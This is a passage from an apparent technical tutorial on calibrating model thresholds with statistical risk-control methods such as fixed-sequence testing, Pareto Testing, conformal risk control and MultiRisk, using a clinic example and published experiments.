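- Pointwise calibration computes a separate upper bound on the event rate for each threshold and takes the lowest threshold that passes, with no correction for the search.
- Uniform calibration uses a bound that is meant to hold for all thresholds at once. Sesia and Svetnik obtained it by simulating how the estimates vary together, which can give a much tighter bound than a Bonferroni correction.
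- Fixed-sequence calibration follows two paths, each at δ/2. One starts at a predicted survival of 90%, where an accurate model should be near the limit, and moves down. The other starts at 95%, in case 90% is already too lenient.

Many patients leave a study before anyone knows whether they will have an event. The bounds correct for this with a second model and mostly rely on large-sample approximations, so all the guarantees are approximate.

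Sesia and Svetnik fitted models to the records of 7,000 patients and used these models to simulate new event times, so that they would know the true outcomes. They repeated this 100 times, each time with 5,000 patients for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for evaluation. When the survival model was of the same type as the one that generated the data, pointwise calibration broke the 10% limit in an estimated 19% of runs at three months. The uniform and fixed-sequence methods stayed within the allowed 10% at every horizon, and the fixed-sequence method generally selected more patients.

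This advantage disappeared when calibration data were scarce. The fixed-sequence method's count of selected patients fell more steeply than any other method's and dropped below the uniform method's. Noisy estimates make an early threshold more likely to fail by chance. One such failure ends testing along that path, whereas a uniform bound can still certify a threshold further along.

The same pattern appears in the real records, where Sesia and Svetnik averaged over 100 random splits. The table gives results for one of their survival models, which uses gradient boosting. Each entry is the average number of patients selected out of 1,000, followed by the share of splits in which the method selected anyone.

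| Period | Pointwise | Uniform | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 788 (100%) | 705 (100%) | 740 (100%) |
| 3 months | 446 (100%) | 195 (85%) | 346 (87%) |
| 6 months | 76 (75%) | 9 (29%) | 17 (12%) |
| 9 months | 5 (15%) | 2 (7%) | 0 (0%) |

At three months, fixed-sequence calibration selects nearly 80% more patients than the uniform method. At six months its average is still higher, but the difference is within the margin of error. It also selects nobody in 88% of the six-month splits. When it does select patients, it selects about 140 on average, compared with about 30 for the uniform method. A hospital that calibrates only once would probably care more about how often the method selects nobody than about its average.

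## How is a good testing order found?

Fixed-sequence testing works well only if the acceptable settings come early in the list, and two opposed limits make it hard for the clinic to put them there. The pairs that meet both limits lie in the middle of the range, and their exact location depends on the model. Each extra parameter makes the search harder because it multiplies the size of the grid. With 100 possible values for each threshold, the clinic has 5,050 pairs in which the lower threshold doesn't exceed the upper one. A third parameter with 100 values would raise that to 505,000 combinations.

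The clinic can learn an order from data, as long as it tests on different data. It uses some of its labelled patients to choose the order, then runs fixed-sequence testing on the rest.

### Split fixed-sequence testing

Angelopoulos and colleagues propose a simple version for problems in which every parameter affects every risk:

1. Divide the calibration data into a selection part and a testing part.
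2. On the selection part, compute the m separate p-values p_1, …, p_m of every setting.
3. For each target β = 0, 1/D, 2/D, …, 1, where D is the number of steps, find the setting with the smallest value of max_l |p_l − β|.
4. Remove repeated settings and run fixed-sequence testing on this list at level δ, with p-values from the testing part only.

The list starts with settings that seem to meet every limit easily and moves towards settings that seem to break them all. Each step favours settings with similar p-values across the limits. For β = 0.05, a pair of thresholds with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 comes before a pair with 0.001 and 0.05. The idea is that a setting that meets one limit easily and another only barely has probably gone too far in one direction.

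### Why the guarantee survives the split

The proof for fixed-sequence testing requires that the first bad setting in the list not depend on which patients the clinic tests on. After the clinic chooses its list using the selection patients, the testing patients are still independent draws from the same distribution. The probability of a false certification is therefore at most δ for each possible list, and so also on average over all lists.

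As with any fixed order, a poor list reduces only the clinic's statistical power. The clinic could therefore find the order using selection patients from another hospital's records.

The clinic has to accept the result, even if nothing passes. If it then swaps the two parts and tries again at the full δ, the probability of a false certification can reach 2δ, as it can when the clinic tries two orders.

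Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for testing. The table shows how this affects tests of the clinic's 10% error limit, with 1,000 patients in total, δ = 0.10 and the exact binomial test. The last column gives the chance that a pair with a true error rate of 7% passes if the clinic tests it first.

| Procedure | Patients in the test | Most errors that pass | Chance of passing at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
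| Fixed sequence, good order known beforehand | 1,000 | 87 (8.7%) | 98% |
| Fixed sequence, order learned on half the data | 500 | 40 (8.0%) | 83% |
| Bonferroni over 5,050 pairs | 1,000 | 62 (6.2%) | 18% |

Setting aside half the patients reduces power much less here than correcting for 5,050 pairs would. The split does more harm in very small samples. With 40 patients, the clinic could certify a single fixed setting that made one error, but if it tests on 20 of them, it can't certify even a setting with no errors.

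### Pareto Testing

Split fixed-sequence testing orders settings only by the risks that have limits. The clinic may also have a free objective, which is a quantity it wants to minimise but doesn't need to certify, such as the number of missed diseases. Two pairs with nearly the same p-values may miss very different numbers of diseases, but the order doesn't account for this.

Pareto Testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced in 2022, brings the free objectives into the search:

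1. Divide the calibration data into a selection part and a testing part.
2. On the selection part, estimate every risk and every free objective. Keep only the settings on the Pareto frontier, where no other setting is better on one objective without being worse on another.
3. Compute the largest p-value of each remaining setting, still on the selection part, and sort the settings from the smallest value to the largest.
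4. Run fixed-sequence testing in this order on the testing part at level δ.
5. Deploy the certified setting with the best free objective on the testing part.

Suppose the clinic puts 500 patients in each part and gets these results for four pairs of thresholds on the selection part.

| Pair | Wrong answers | Referrals | Missed diseases | p-value, errors | p-value, referrals | Place in the order |
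|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 75 | 9 | 0.012 | 0.0024 | 1 |
| B | 37 | 80 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.013 | not tested |
| C | 33 | 85 | 6 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 2 |
| D | 30 | 95 | 4 | 0.0010 | 0.31 | 3 |

B is not on the frontier because A does better on all three measures. Suppose the largest p-values on the testing part are 0.039 for A, 0.080 for C and 0.39 for D. A and C pass, D fails, and the clinic deploys C because it misses fewer diseases than A.

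With the same four pairs, the clinic using split fixed-sequence testing would test A and then B, but never C. B's two p-values are close together, so B is a better match than C or D for every β from 0.02 upwards.

Sorting by p-value, not by the raw gap between score and limit, puts limits of different kinds on one scale.

When there are several limits, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues suggest an optional second filter. A setting can be on the frontier only because its referral rate is far below the limit, which doesn't help a clinic that is content with 20%. The filter therefore compares settings only on their largest estimated p-value and their free objectives. If there is one free objective, each step along the filtered list raises that p-value and improves the free objective, since otherwise the earlier setting would have beaten the later one on both. The order then runs from the settings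 that look safest to those with the best free objective, and the last setting to pass is usually the one the clinic wants.

With several free objectives, the clinic may have several certified settings with different trade-offs. It can also mix them, for example by using A for a random 60% of patients and C for the rest. Each risk of the mixture is a weighted average of that risk under A and under C, so the mixture meets any limit that both A and C meet.

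Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also propose repeating the tests for a range of limits to draw a certified trade-off curve. Each point on that curve has its own failure probability δ. If the clinic looks at the whole curve before choosing a limit, it is searching again, and δ doesn't account for that search.

### Finding objects in photographs

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed split fixed-sequence testing for a system that finds the objects in a photograph, outlines each one and lists its possible labels. They used a ready-made detector from Facebook's Detectron2 library and photographs from MS COCO. The system's three thresholds mainly determined how many objects it reported, how large the outlines were and how many labels it listed. The grid had 50 × 5 × 25 = 6,250 combinations of these thresholds.

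Each threshold could affect all three risks:

- R_1 is one minus recall, the share of the real objects that the system finds and labels correctly.
- R_2 is one minus the average overlap between predicted and true outlines. The overlap is the number of pixels in both outlines divided by the number in either.
- R_3 is one minus coverage, the share of reported objects whose label list contains the true label.

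A reported object that isn't there counts as a failure in both R_2 and R_3, so the limits are harder to meet than they look.

The first two limits were 0.5. For the third, the paper's text gives 0.75 and its figure captions give 0.25. These numbers agree if 0.75 is the limit on R_3 and 0.25 is the corresponding minimum for coverage, which is the quantity plotted. Subtracting 0.5 from 1 gives 0.5 again, so the first two limits are the same under either convention.

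The researchers randomly divided 5,000 photographs into 3,000 for calibration and 2,000 for evaluation, and repeated this 1,000 times with δ = 0.10. They compared split fixed-sequence testing with Bonferroni's rule. From the certified settings, they chose the one with the shortest label lists, then the most reported objects and then the best outlines. Under both procedures, coverage ended up close to its required minimum, while recall and overlap were well above theirs. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to shortening the label lists first, which reduces coverage to near its minimum but leaves the other two risks well within their limits. The experiment shows that the method can handle three interdependent risks, but the researchers give no figure for how much the learned order gained over Bonferroni's rule.

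### Speeding up BERT

The experiments in Pareto Testing show more clearly how much a better order helps. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed to run BERT, the language model from the earlier experiment with class limits. They could drop unimportant words as the text passed through the network, stop at an early layer once the prediction's confidence was high enough, or remove some of the attention heads, the units that relate words to each other. With 20, 18 and 18 thresholds for these three methods, there were 6,480 settings.

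The five tasks were judging film reviews (IMDB), sorting news by topic (AG News), matching questions with answers (QNLI), spotting duplicate questions (QQP) and deciding how two sentences are logically related (MNLI). Calibration sets ranged from 3,400 examples for QNLI to 10,000 for MNLI. The risk was again the accuracy lost by speeding up the model, with the same range of limits as before, and the free objective was the amount of computation.

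On the paper's main efficiency measure, Pareto Testing found the most efficient settings of any valid method for every task and limit. The table shows a second measure, how many times fewer arithmetic operations the faster model needed under a 5% limit. Each entry is an average over ten random splits. The graph method spreads the error budget through the three-dimensional grid, as in sequential graphical testing.

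| Method | AG News | IMDB | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph over the grid | 2.89 | 4.45 | 1.59 | 2.16 |
| Split fixed-sequence testing | 2.38 | 1.99 | 1.50 | 2.15 |
| Pareto Testing | 3.00 | 4.82 | 1.59 | 2.18 |

Pareto Testing's advantage depends heavily on the task. On IMDB, it more than doubled the speed-up of split fixed-sequence testing. With the limit at 2.5%, its speed-up was still 4.82, while the other two methods fell to about 1.7. On QNLI and QQP, all three methods had similar speed-ups, with the graph method slightly ahead at the 2.5% limit.

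Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues attribute the gap to settings that have similar accuracy but need very different amounts of computation. Sorting by p-value alone mixes slow and fast settings, so testing may stop before it reaches the fast ones. Their results for the opposite problem fit this explanation less well. When they limited computation and minimised the loss of accuracy, these three methods never differed by more than two percentage points.

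In 100 splits of QNLI with a 5% limit, two procedures that didn't correct for the search, one using scores alone and the other uncorrected p-values, broke the limit more often than the allowed 10%. All the valid methods stayed within 10%. Across the tasks, Pareto Testing's settings needed only slightly more computation than the uncorrected ones. The margin that a test requires is small with several thousand calibration examples, so a clinic with a few hundred patients shouldn't expect so small an increase.

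On MNLI, with limits on the average loss and the loss in the worst class, Pareto Testing again found settings that needed less computation than those found by the graph method and split fixed-sequence testing. A simpler variant, which builds its list by solving a series of optimisation problems with all limits tightened by the same margin, did about equally well. It fell behind on AG News when the second limit was on how often the model could decline to answer. The loss of accuracy and the share of declined cases change at different rates, so tightening both limits by the same margin misses useful combinations. The full frontier includes them, although split fixed-sequence testing did about as well as Pareto Testing in this case.

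Pareto Testing doesn't require the user to evaluate the whole grid. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also tested it on AG News using a standard optimiser that chooses which settings to try next. They got reasonable results with as few as 50 evaluations and better results with more, though the full grid still did better at some limits.

### Searching only near the limit

Evaluations take a lot of computation when λ affects training, because every new setting requires training a new model. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, argue that Pareto Testing wastes much of its search in such cases because it maps the whole frontier, including settings that have almost no chance of passing and others that would pass easily but perform badly on the free objective. When only a few settings can be evaluated, this leaves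 few candidates near the limit, where the best certified setting usually is.

The method searches only a region of interest around the highest score that can still pass the test. For the clinic's 10% error limit, with 500 testing patients, that score is 8.0%. A pair of thresholds with an estimated error rate of 2% would pass but refer far too many patients, and a pair at 15% would fail, so neither is worth evaluating. The region's boundaries depend on δ, the limits and the sizes of the two data sets.

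Bayesian optimisation carries out the search by fitting a fast-to-evaluate statistical model to the settings evaluated so far and using the model's predictions, with their uncertainty, to pick the next setting. It picks the candidate that is predicted to add the most hypervolume, which is the volume of the region between the settings found so far and a fixed reference point. Every point in this region is worse than at least one of those settings on all objectives.

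Suppose the objectives are the error rate and the amount of computation as a share of the full model's, and the reference point is at 10% errors and 60% computation. A setting with 8% errors and 50% computation covers an area of 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. A second setting with 7% errors and 55% computation adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. A setting with 15% errors adds nothing, nor does one with 2% errors and 80% computation, because each exceeds the reference point on at least one objective. Researchers usually put the reference point at the worst possible values, so every setting on the frontier counts. Moving it inwards confines the search to the region of interest.

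The candidates then go through hypothesis tests on separate calibration data, so the guarantee is as strong as before. *Risk Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, a later conference poster by Laufer Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, lists applications with two to twelve adjustable parameters, including fairness, image generation and the pruning of language models. It reports that guided search minimises the free objective better than the methods it was compared with, though this claim is qualitative. The benefit should be largest when the user can evaluate only a few candidates, because a dense grid would include plenty near the limit anyway.

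The method is less flexible than Pareto Testing, though, because its region of interest is specific to one set of limits. A clinic that later lowers its error limit from 10% to 5% may have to search again and retrain its models. With Pareto Testing, it could reuse the frontier, sort it by the new p-values and run the tests.

### Replacing the list with a graph

In a fixed sequence, one unlucky failure blocks every later setting, even settings that have little in common with the one that failed. Farzaneh and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Selection via Hypothesis Testing on Reliability Graphs*, replace the list with a graph, so that a failure blocks only the settings that depend on it. Their method, reliability-graph Pareto testing, has four steps:

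1. Find the Pareto frontier on the selection part.
2. Score the settings by comparing them in pairs, and group those with similar scores into levels, with the most reliable level first. The comparisons combine p-values from the selection part with any prior opinion about which setting is more reliable.
3. For each setting below the first level, choose parents in the level above. A regression picks the settings whose losses best predict its own.
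4. On the testing part, work down the levels and test a setting only if all of its parents have passed. An existing procedure called DAGGER sets the p-value cut-offs.

(The printed formula for the comparisons gives the setting with the larger p-value the higher probability of being reliable, which is the wrong way round. The mistake would affect the order of the tests but not their validity.)

The method imposes no testing order when there is only one level, and it reduces to a single ordered list, as in Pareto Testing, when there are as many levels as settings.

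The main experiment was a search for the shortest prompt that kept a language model's error rate at or below 20%. A larger model wrote 100 candidate prompts for each of three tasks. Farzaneh and Simeone used 1,000 examples each for selection, testing and evaluation, over 100 random splits. The prior judgments came from another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, which predicted which of two prompts was likely to work better. The graph method found shorter prompts than Learn then Test and Pareto Testing on all three tasks. In a translation experiment with 32 settings, it scored better on one quality measure while keeping another at or above a minimum. The gain was small, since the plotted scores run only from about 0.35 to 0.38.

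These comparisons are weaker evidence about the original Pareto Testing than they seem. All three methods controlled the false discovery rate (the average share of bad settings among the certified ones), and Farzaneh and Simeone had to modify Pareto Testing to do this. Their version can continue after a failure, but this requires stricter early tests. With δ = 0.10 and five allowed failures, for instance, it tests the first five settings at 0.02, while the original tests every setting at 0.10. The graph method also used GPT-4 Turbo's opinions, and the other two didn't.

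Farzaneh and Simeone tested how much those opinions mattered by reversing a random share of them. The selected prompts became longer as the share grew, and the method certified nothing when the share was above 60%. The false discovery rate stayed below 10% throughout, as the theory requires. They also varied the number of levels from 1 to 100 and found that an intermediate number gave the shortest prompts. They have no theory of the method's power, so a user has to choose the number of levels by experiment.

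More seriously, the method gives up the guarantee for the setting that the user deploys. It certified sets of prompts with an average false discovery rate of about 9%, but Farzaneh and Simeone then took the shortest prompt from each set. Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't cover a prompt chosen this way, as the clinic found when it picked the pair with the fewest referrals. A clinic can use a learned graph and keep the stronger guarantee by running sequential graphical testing on the graph. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already suggested learning such a graph from a separate part of the data.

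## How does conformal risk control handle several limits?

Conformal risk control and Learn then Test have several authors in common, and both choose thresholds on held-out data, but they work differently. Conformal risk control relies on exchangeable examples and a monotone loss, and its guarantee holds only in expectation, so some calibration sets may well lead to a setting that breaks the limit. It uses no null hypotheses, p-values or failure probability δ.

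### The rule and its proof

Suppose the clinic fixes the midpoint between its two thresholds and adjusts only the width of the band of scores that it refers to a doctor. Let λ be this width. Widening the band turns answers into referrals, so each patient's error loss can only fall as λ grows. Let B be the largest possible loss, which is 1 here. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the smallest λ for which

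(n·R̂(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over the n calibration patients and one imaginary extra patient with the worst possible loss. If no width passes, the clinic uses the widest band. The theorem assumes that the loss at this most cautious setting never exceeds α.

The proof compares this rule with one that the clinic could use only if it already knew the next patient's loss:

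1. Let λ′ be the smallest width at which the average loss over all n + 1 patients, including the next one, is at most α.
2. λ′ doesn't depend on the order of the patients. Because they are exchangeable, the next patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the expected loss at λ′ is at most α.
3. The real rule counts the next patient's loss as B, which is never too low. Any width that passes the real rule therefore passes the imaginary one too, so the chosen width λ̂ is at least λ′.
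4. Since the loss is monotone, the loss at λ̂ is no higher than the loss at λ′, and its expectation is also at most α.

(The losses must also be right-continuous in λ, which, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* notes, holds in many practical cases.)

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.10, a width passes if its score is at most 0.0991, which allows 99 wrong answers. The correction for the unknown patient lowers the cutoff by only 0.0009. Nine patients with no errors are enough to meet a 10% limit, whereas the exact binomial test at δ = 0.10 requires 22.

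The rule also keeps the expected loss close to the limit. If the losses are independent draws, are never negative, and have zero probability of jumping at any given width, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 9.8% for the clinic.

### What a stricter cut-off buys

The tests from earlier sections allow fewer errors than the conformal rule. The table shows what the clinic gets in return, assuming a fine grid of widths and, for the two tests, a fixed sequence from the widest band to the narrowest.

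| Method | Most errors that pass | Average true error rate of the chosen width | Calibration sets that lead to a rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 99 | 10.0% | 48% |
| Exact binomial test, δ = 0.10 | 87 | 8.8% | 9% |
| Hoeffding test, δ = 0.10 | 66 | 6.7% | under 0.1% |

Under conformal risk control, nearly half of all clinics would have a true error rate above the limit. Most would exceed it only slightly, and about 5% would have a rate above 11.6%. A test protects the clinic against an unlucky calibration sample, but it widens the band and leads to more referrals.

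Experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues show the same pattern. In one, a model outlined polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, although some of that variation comes from the 781 images used for evaluation. Another experiment used 4,000 calibration photographs from MS COCO, and the loss was the share of objects missed. The average loss was 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points.

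### Several limits on one parameter

When every loss falls as λ grows, the clinic can handle several limits by finding the smallest acceptable width for each and deploying the largest of these widths.

With both the 10% limit on wrong answers and the 2% limit on missed diseases, the rule allows 99 wrong answers and 19 missed diseases among 1,000 patients.

| Width of the band | Wrong answers | Missed diseases | Referrals |
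|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | 24 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 94 | 21 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 78 | 16 | 110 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 10 | 150 |

The limit on wrong answers requires a width of 0.2 and the limit on missed diseases requires 0.3, so the clinic uses 0.3. Widening the band can only lower both losses, so both expected losses stay within their limits.

The clinic doesn't need to correct for the number of limits. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the result for any number of losses, even infinitely many. The guarantee holds in expectation for each limit separately.

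This argument fails for the referral limit, because referrals rise as the band widens. A narrower band is more cautious for referrals, so running the rule in reverse gives a largest acceptable width. Suppose a weaker model needs a width of at least 0.6 to meet the error limit and at most 0.5 to meet the referral limit. Neither width is more cautious for both limits, any width between them meets neither limit, and there is no safe setting to fall back on.

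If the two ranges of widths overlap, the clinic can pick a width from the overlap, but whether they overlap depends on the calibration data. If the clinic deploys nothing when they don't, and counts the loss as zero, the same proof shows that both expected losses stay within their limits. But if the ranges overlap for only half of all calibration sets, the average error rate among clinics that deploy could be as high as 20%, because the zeros from the other half bring the overall average down to 10%.

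### Two filters in a fixed order

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) handles conflicts that arise when each case passes through a series of filters in order of priority. Each filter compares a score with its own threshold, and the first score above its threshold determines what happens to the case.

Suppose the clinic adds a filter for image quality. If an image's blur score S_1 is above a threshold t_1, a nurse takes the image again. Otherwise, if the model's uncertainty score S_2 is above t_2, the image goes to a doctor. The model answers the remaining cases. A setting λ is now the pair (t_1, t_2), and the losses are

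- retakes, with a loss of 1 if S_1 > t_1 and 0 otherwise,
- referrals, with a loss of 1 if S_1 ≤ t_1 and S_2 > t_2 and 0 otherwise.

The clinic allows retakes in at most 5% of cases and referrals in at most 20%, and wants as few wrong answers as possible. Raising t_1 reduces retakes but sends more images to the second filter, which refers some of them. The limits conflict, but t_2 has no effect on retakes, so the clinic can set t_1 first. It should choose the lowest t_1 that the retake limit allows and then the lowest t_2 that the referral limit allows, because lower thresholds stop more of the cases that the model would get wrong.

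Joshi and colleagues show that lowering each threshold until the average loss on the calibration data reaches its limit does not guarantee that the risks stay within their limits. This procedure, which they call MultiRisk-Base, does not account for the next patient, whose loss could be much larger than any in the sample.

The problem appears in a simulation. The cost at the first filter is 4.6 with probability 5.5% and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The cost at the second filter is 90 with probability 1% and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The limit on each average cost is 0.23, and each calibration set has only 20 cases. Across 5,000 calibration sets, MultiRisk-Base had average costs of 0.243 at the first filter and 0.665 at the second. About 82% of sets of this size contain no cost of 90, so the procedure usually sets the second threshold as if costs never exceeded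 1.

### How MultiRisk repairs the procedure

Adding the worst-case term B/(n + 1) to each average isn't enough for the proof. Conformal risk control depends on treating all n + 1 patients alike, but the clinic chooses t_1 from the calibration patients only. By the time it tunes t_2, the next patient already has a different role from the others. MultiRisk deals with this by tuning t_2 against a slightly higher first threshold than the one the clinic deploys:

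1. Set t_1 with the conformal rule and the limit α_1.
2. Run the rule again with a reduced limit, α_1 − B/(n + 1). This gives a second value, t_1⁺, which is at least as high as t_1.
3. Set t_2 with the conformal rule and the limit α_2, counting referrals as if the first threshold were t_1⁺.
4. Deploy t_1 and t_2.

A threshold t′ that treats all n + 1 patients alike always lies between t_1 and t_1⁺. The clinic can't calculate t′, but it doesn't need to. Because t_1⁺ lets through at least as many images as t′, the t_2 from step 3 is high enough to control referrals at t′. The deployed t_1 lets through no more images than t′, so its referral loss is no higher. The expected referral loss is therefore at most α_2.

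The correction is small when the costs are small compared with n. With 1,000 patients, the reduced limit allows the clinic 48 retakes instead of 49. In step 3, the clinic therefore counts referrals as if one more image had passed the first filter. In the simulation, where n = 20 and costs could reach 90, the worst-case term for the second filter was 90/21, or about 4.3, far above the limit of 0.23. MultiRisk raised the second filter's threshold to its maximum, so that filter never stopped anything. The average costs were 0.085 and zero, both within their limits.

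With more filters, MultiRisk computes more cautious versions of each earlier threshold. It computes six thresholds for three filters and 55 for ten, which takes far less computing than searching all combinations. Adding another filter at the end doesn't change the thresholds the clinic has already chosen.

(Joshi and colleagues print a smaller reduction, (V_max − V_min)/(n + 1), where V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest costs of stopping a case. But a case that passes a filter costs nothing there, so the inequality behind their proof can fail when V_min is above zero. Setting V_min to zero in the algorithm, as they do in their language-model experiment, gives the reduction in step 2.)

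Under further conditions, including continuous scores and strictly positive costs, Joshi and colleagues show that each expected loss falls below its limit by at most a constant divided by n + 1, an O(1/n) tightness result. The constant grows quickly with the number of filters. For costs between 0.5 and 1, their formula gives 1.5, 5.5 and 17.5 for the first three limits and 161.5 for the fifth. With 1,000 cases, the gap is at most 1.7 percentage points for the third limit, but the bound for the fifth is 16 points, which is too loose to be useful for a 10% limit. The actual gap may be smaller than the bound, and a loose bound doesn't affect the guarantee that the limits hold.

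They also bound how far the free objective can be from its best possible value. With m filters, the bound shrinks like (log n/n)^(1/(2ν^m)), where ν is at least 1 and is larger when few cases have scores near some possible thresholds. For ν = 2 and three filters, the exponent is 1/16, so even a thousandfold increase in data would reduce the bound by only about a third. If the scores take only finitely many values, the bound shrinks almost exponentially fast.

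### Filtering a language model's answers

Joshi and colleagues tried three filters on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts for research on harmful answers. The answers came from Alpaca-7B-Reproduced, a language model. The first filter used a score for content about violent crime, indiscriminate weapons or self-harm, and the second a score for non-violent crime, defamation or breaches of privacy. Another language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, supplied both scores. The third filter used perplexity, which is higher when Alpaca gave its own wording a lower probability. If any score was too high, the system refused to answer.

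A separate model rated each answer's helpfulness. Each limit capped the average unhelpfulness of the refusals that one filter caused, and the free objective was the average unhelpfulness of the answers that passed. Joshi and colleagues kept two limits at 10% of the largest loss in the calibration data and varied the third from 10% to 50% in 101 steps. They used 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

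MultiRisk and MultiRisk-Base gave nearly the same results. Both kept the three average costs close to their limits and achieved a lower free objective than three versions of Learn then Test with different values of δ.

The comparison puts Learn then Test at a disadvantage. To turn its high-probability guarantee into one in expectation, Joshi and colleagues assume that the loss reaches its maximum, V_max, whenever the guarantee fails. In practice, a setting that wrongly passes a test usually exceeds the limit by a small amount. Their assumption leads them to run the method with the stricter limit (α − δV_max)/(1 − δ). If the original limit is 10% of the maximum loss, the stricter one is 5.3% at δ = 0.05 and zero at δ = 0.10.

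The MultiRisk paper also corrects for the search with Bonferroni's rule. Every setting is on the Pareto frontier, so Pareto Testing would remove none of them. The paper argues that this makes Pareto Testing no different from Learn then Test here, but Pareto Testing would still learn an order and test each setting at the full δ. The experiment therefore shows how much MultiRisk gains over the most basic form of Learn then Test, not over the best available one.

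The three limits in this experiment restrict the loss from refusing to answer, not the amount of harmful text that gets through. A system that never refuses would have zero loss and meet all of them. A provider that wanted to limit harmful answers directly would need a loss that rises when such an answer passes the filters, and MultiRisk's constraints don't have that form.

The finite-sample guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the experiment either, because it requires a known upper bound on each cost, and the researchers instead used the largest cost in the calibration data. This probably made little difference with 500 cases and moderate costs.

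### Object detection and search engines

The order of the steps also matters when all the losses fall together. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal risk control to an object detector that performs two tasks in sequence. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, the method controls three risks of the form R_1(t_1), R_2(t_1, t_2) and R_3(t_1, t_3), and each loss falls when any of its parameters grows. For instance, t_1 could determine how many detections the system keeps, t_2 how far it enlarges their outlines and t_3 how many labels it lists for each detection.

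Here, more caution in the first step also helps the later ones, so the limits don't conflict. But tuning t_1 and then t_2 on the same photographs raises the same difficulty as in MultiRisk, because the next photograph no longer has the same role as the others. The same kind of proof works if the adjustment is reversed, so that the user tunes t_2 as if t_1 were slightly less cautious than it is. A t_2 that is high enough for that case is also high enough for the deployed t_1.

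A search engine similarly retrieves candidate documents with a fast model and then ranks them with a slower, better one. In *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2025) set one limit for each stage. Retrieving more documents lowers both losses but makes the second stage slower. The second stage cannot rank a relevant document that the first stage missed, so the retrieval parameter has to be cautious enough to make the ranking limit achievable.

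Their conformal method therefore calculates two values of the retrieval parameter. One meets the retrieval limit, and the other meets the ranking limit when the ranking parameter is at its most cautious. The user takes the larger of the two, or an even more cautious value, and then finds the ranking parameter with the usual rule. The retrieval limit has a finite-sample guarantee, but the ranking limit has only an asymptotic one because the user chooses both parameters on the same queries. Xu and colleagues show that splitting the queries between the two stages also gives the ranking limit a finite-sample guarantee, under an additional assumption.

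Another version uses Learn then Test. With 100 possible values of the retrieval parameter, it tests each one against the retrieval limit at level δ/100. For each value that passes, it runs a fixed-sequence test over the ranking parameter, also at level δ/100, starting from the most cautious value. If the ranking parameter also had 100 values, Bonferroni's rule would require testing each of the 10,000 pairs at level δ/10,000.

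Xu and colleagues use the high-probability guarantee of this version to bound the two expected risks by α_1 + δ and α_2 + δ, for losses between 0 and 1. With a 10% limit and δ = 0.10, the bound is 20%, twice the limit. On paper, then, a high-probability method offers little to a user who wants a tight guarantee in expectation.

### Losses that rise and fall

All of these methods need losses that move in a known direction as the setting changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a counterexample in which the last setting produces no errors and all the others are bad. Each bad setting produces errors at random with probability p, independently of the other settings. Suppose p is 30%, the limit is 10% and there are 20 calibration cases. A bad setting passes if it has at most one error, which happens with probability 0.76%. With 1,000 bad settings to try, at least one almost certainly passes and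 is selected, so the expected loss is about 30%.

With 200 calibration cases instead of 20, a bad setting could pass only with at most 19 errors, when 60 would be typical. Even 1,000 such settings would almost never produce a false pass, and the expected loss would be practically zero. So the failure depends on how large the grid is compared with the sample.

One remedy is to replace each loss by the largest value it takes at the current setting or any more cautious one. The new loss is monotone, so the guarantee holds again. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this works well only if the original loss was nearly monotone. It fails for the clinic's referrals because the widest band refers everyone, so the new referral loss is 1 at every width. They also consider making the average risk monotone instead of each patient's loss. That version has an asymptotic guarantee, but they leave open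 whether it has a finite-sample one.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* replaces monotonicity with a finite grid and an allowance for the search. For K settings and independent losses between 0 and B, the expected loss of the usual rule is at most α + D, where

D = B√( ln(2K)/(2n) ) + B/( 2√(2n ln(2K)) ).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the largest chance error over all K settings. The user can subtract D from the limit beforehand to bring the expected loss back to α. The theorem still requires the last setting, the fallback, to have a risk within the reduced limit.

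The same argument works for m limits, but there are now Km chance errors to bound, so Km replaces K in the formula. The formula therefore gives the same result for two limits on 100 settings as for one limit on 200. The values of D below are in percentage points and assume B = 1.

| Calibration examples | 100 settings, one limit | 100 settings, two limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
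| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

A second limit adds very little to the allowance. Finding a fallback setting is harder, because it must now meet every limit at once. A clinic that limits both errors and referrals, where reducing one increases the other, would already have to know a setting that meets both limits.

The allowance for the search is large. To guarantee an expected error rate of 10% with 1,000 patients and 100 settings, the clinic could accept at most 42 errors, compared with 99 for a monotone loss. Learn then Test with Bonferroni's rule and the exact binomial test would accept 71. The two guarantees are different, but controlling only the average usually allows more errors, and here it allows fewer. The paper also develops a version that accounts for the variance of the losses, which should narrow the gap. It proves that no better rate than √(log K/n) is possible in general for this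 selection rule, although another rule might do better. If the loss changes only gradually with λ, the allowance does not depend on the number of settings.

### Stability in place of monotonicity

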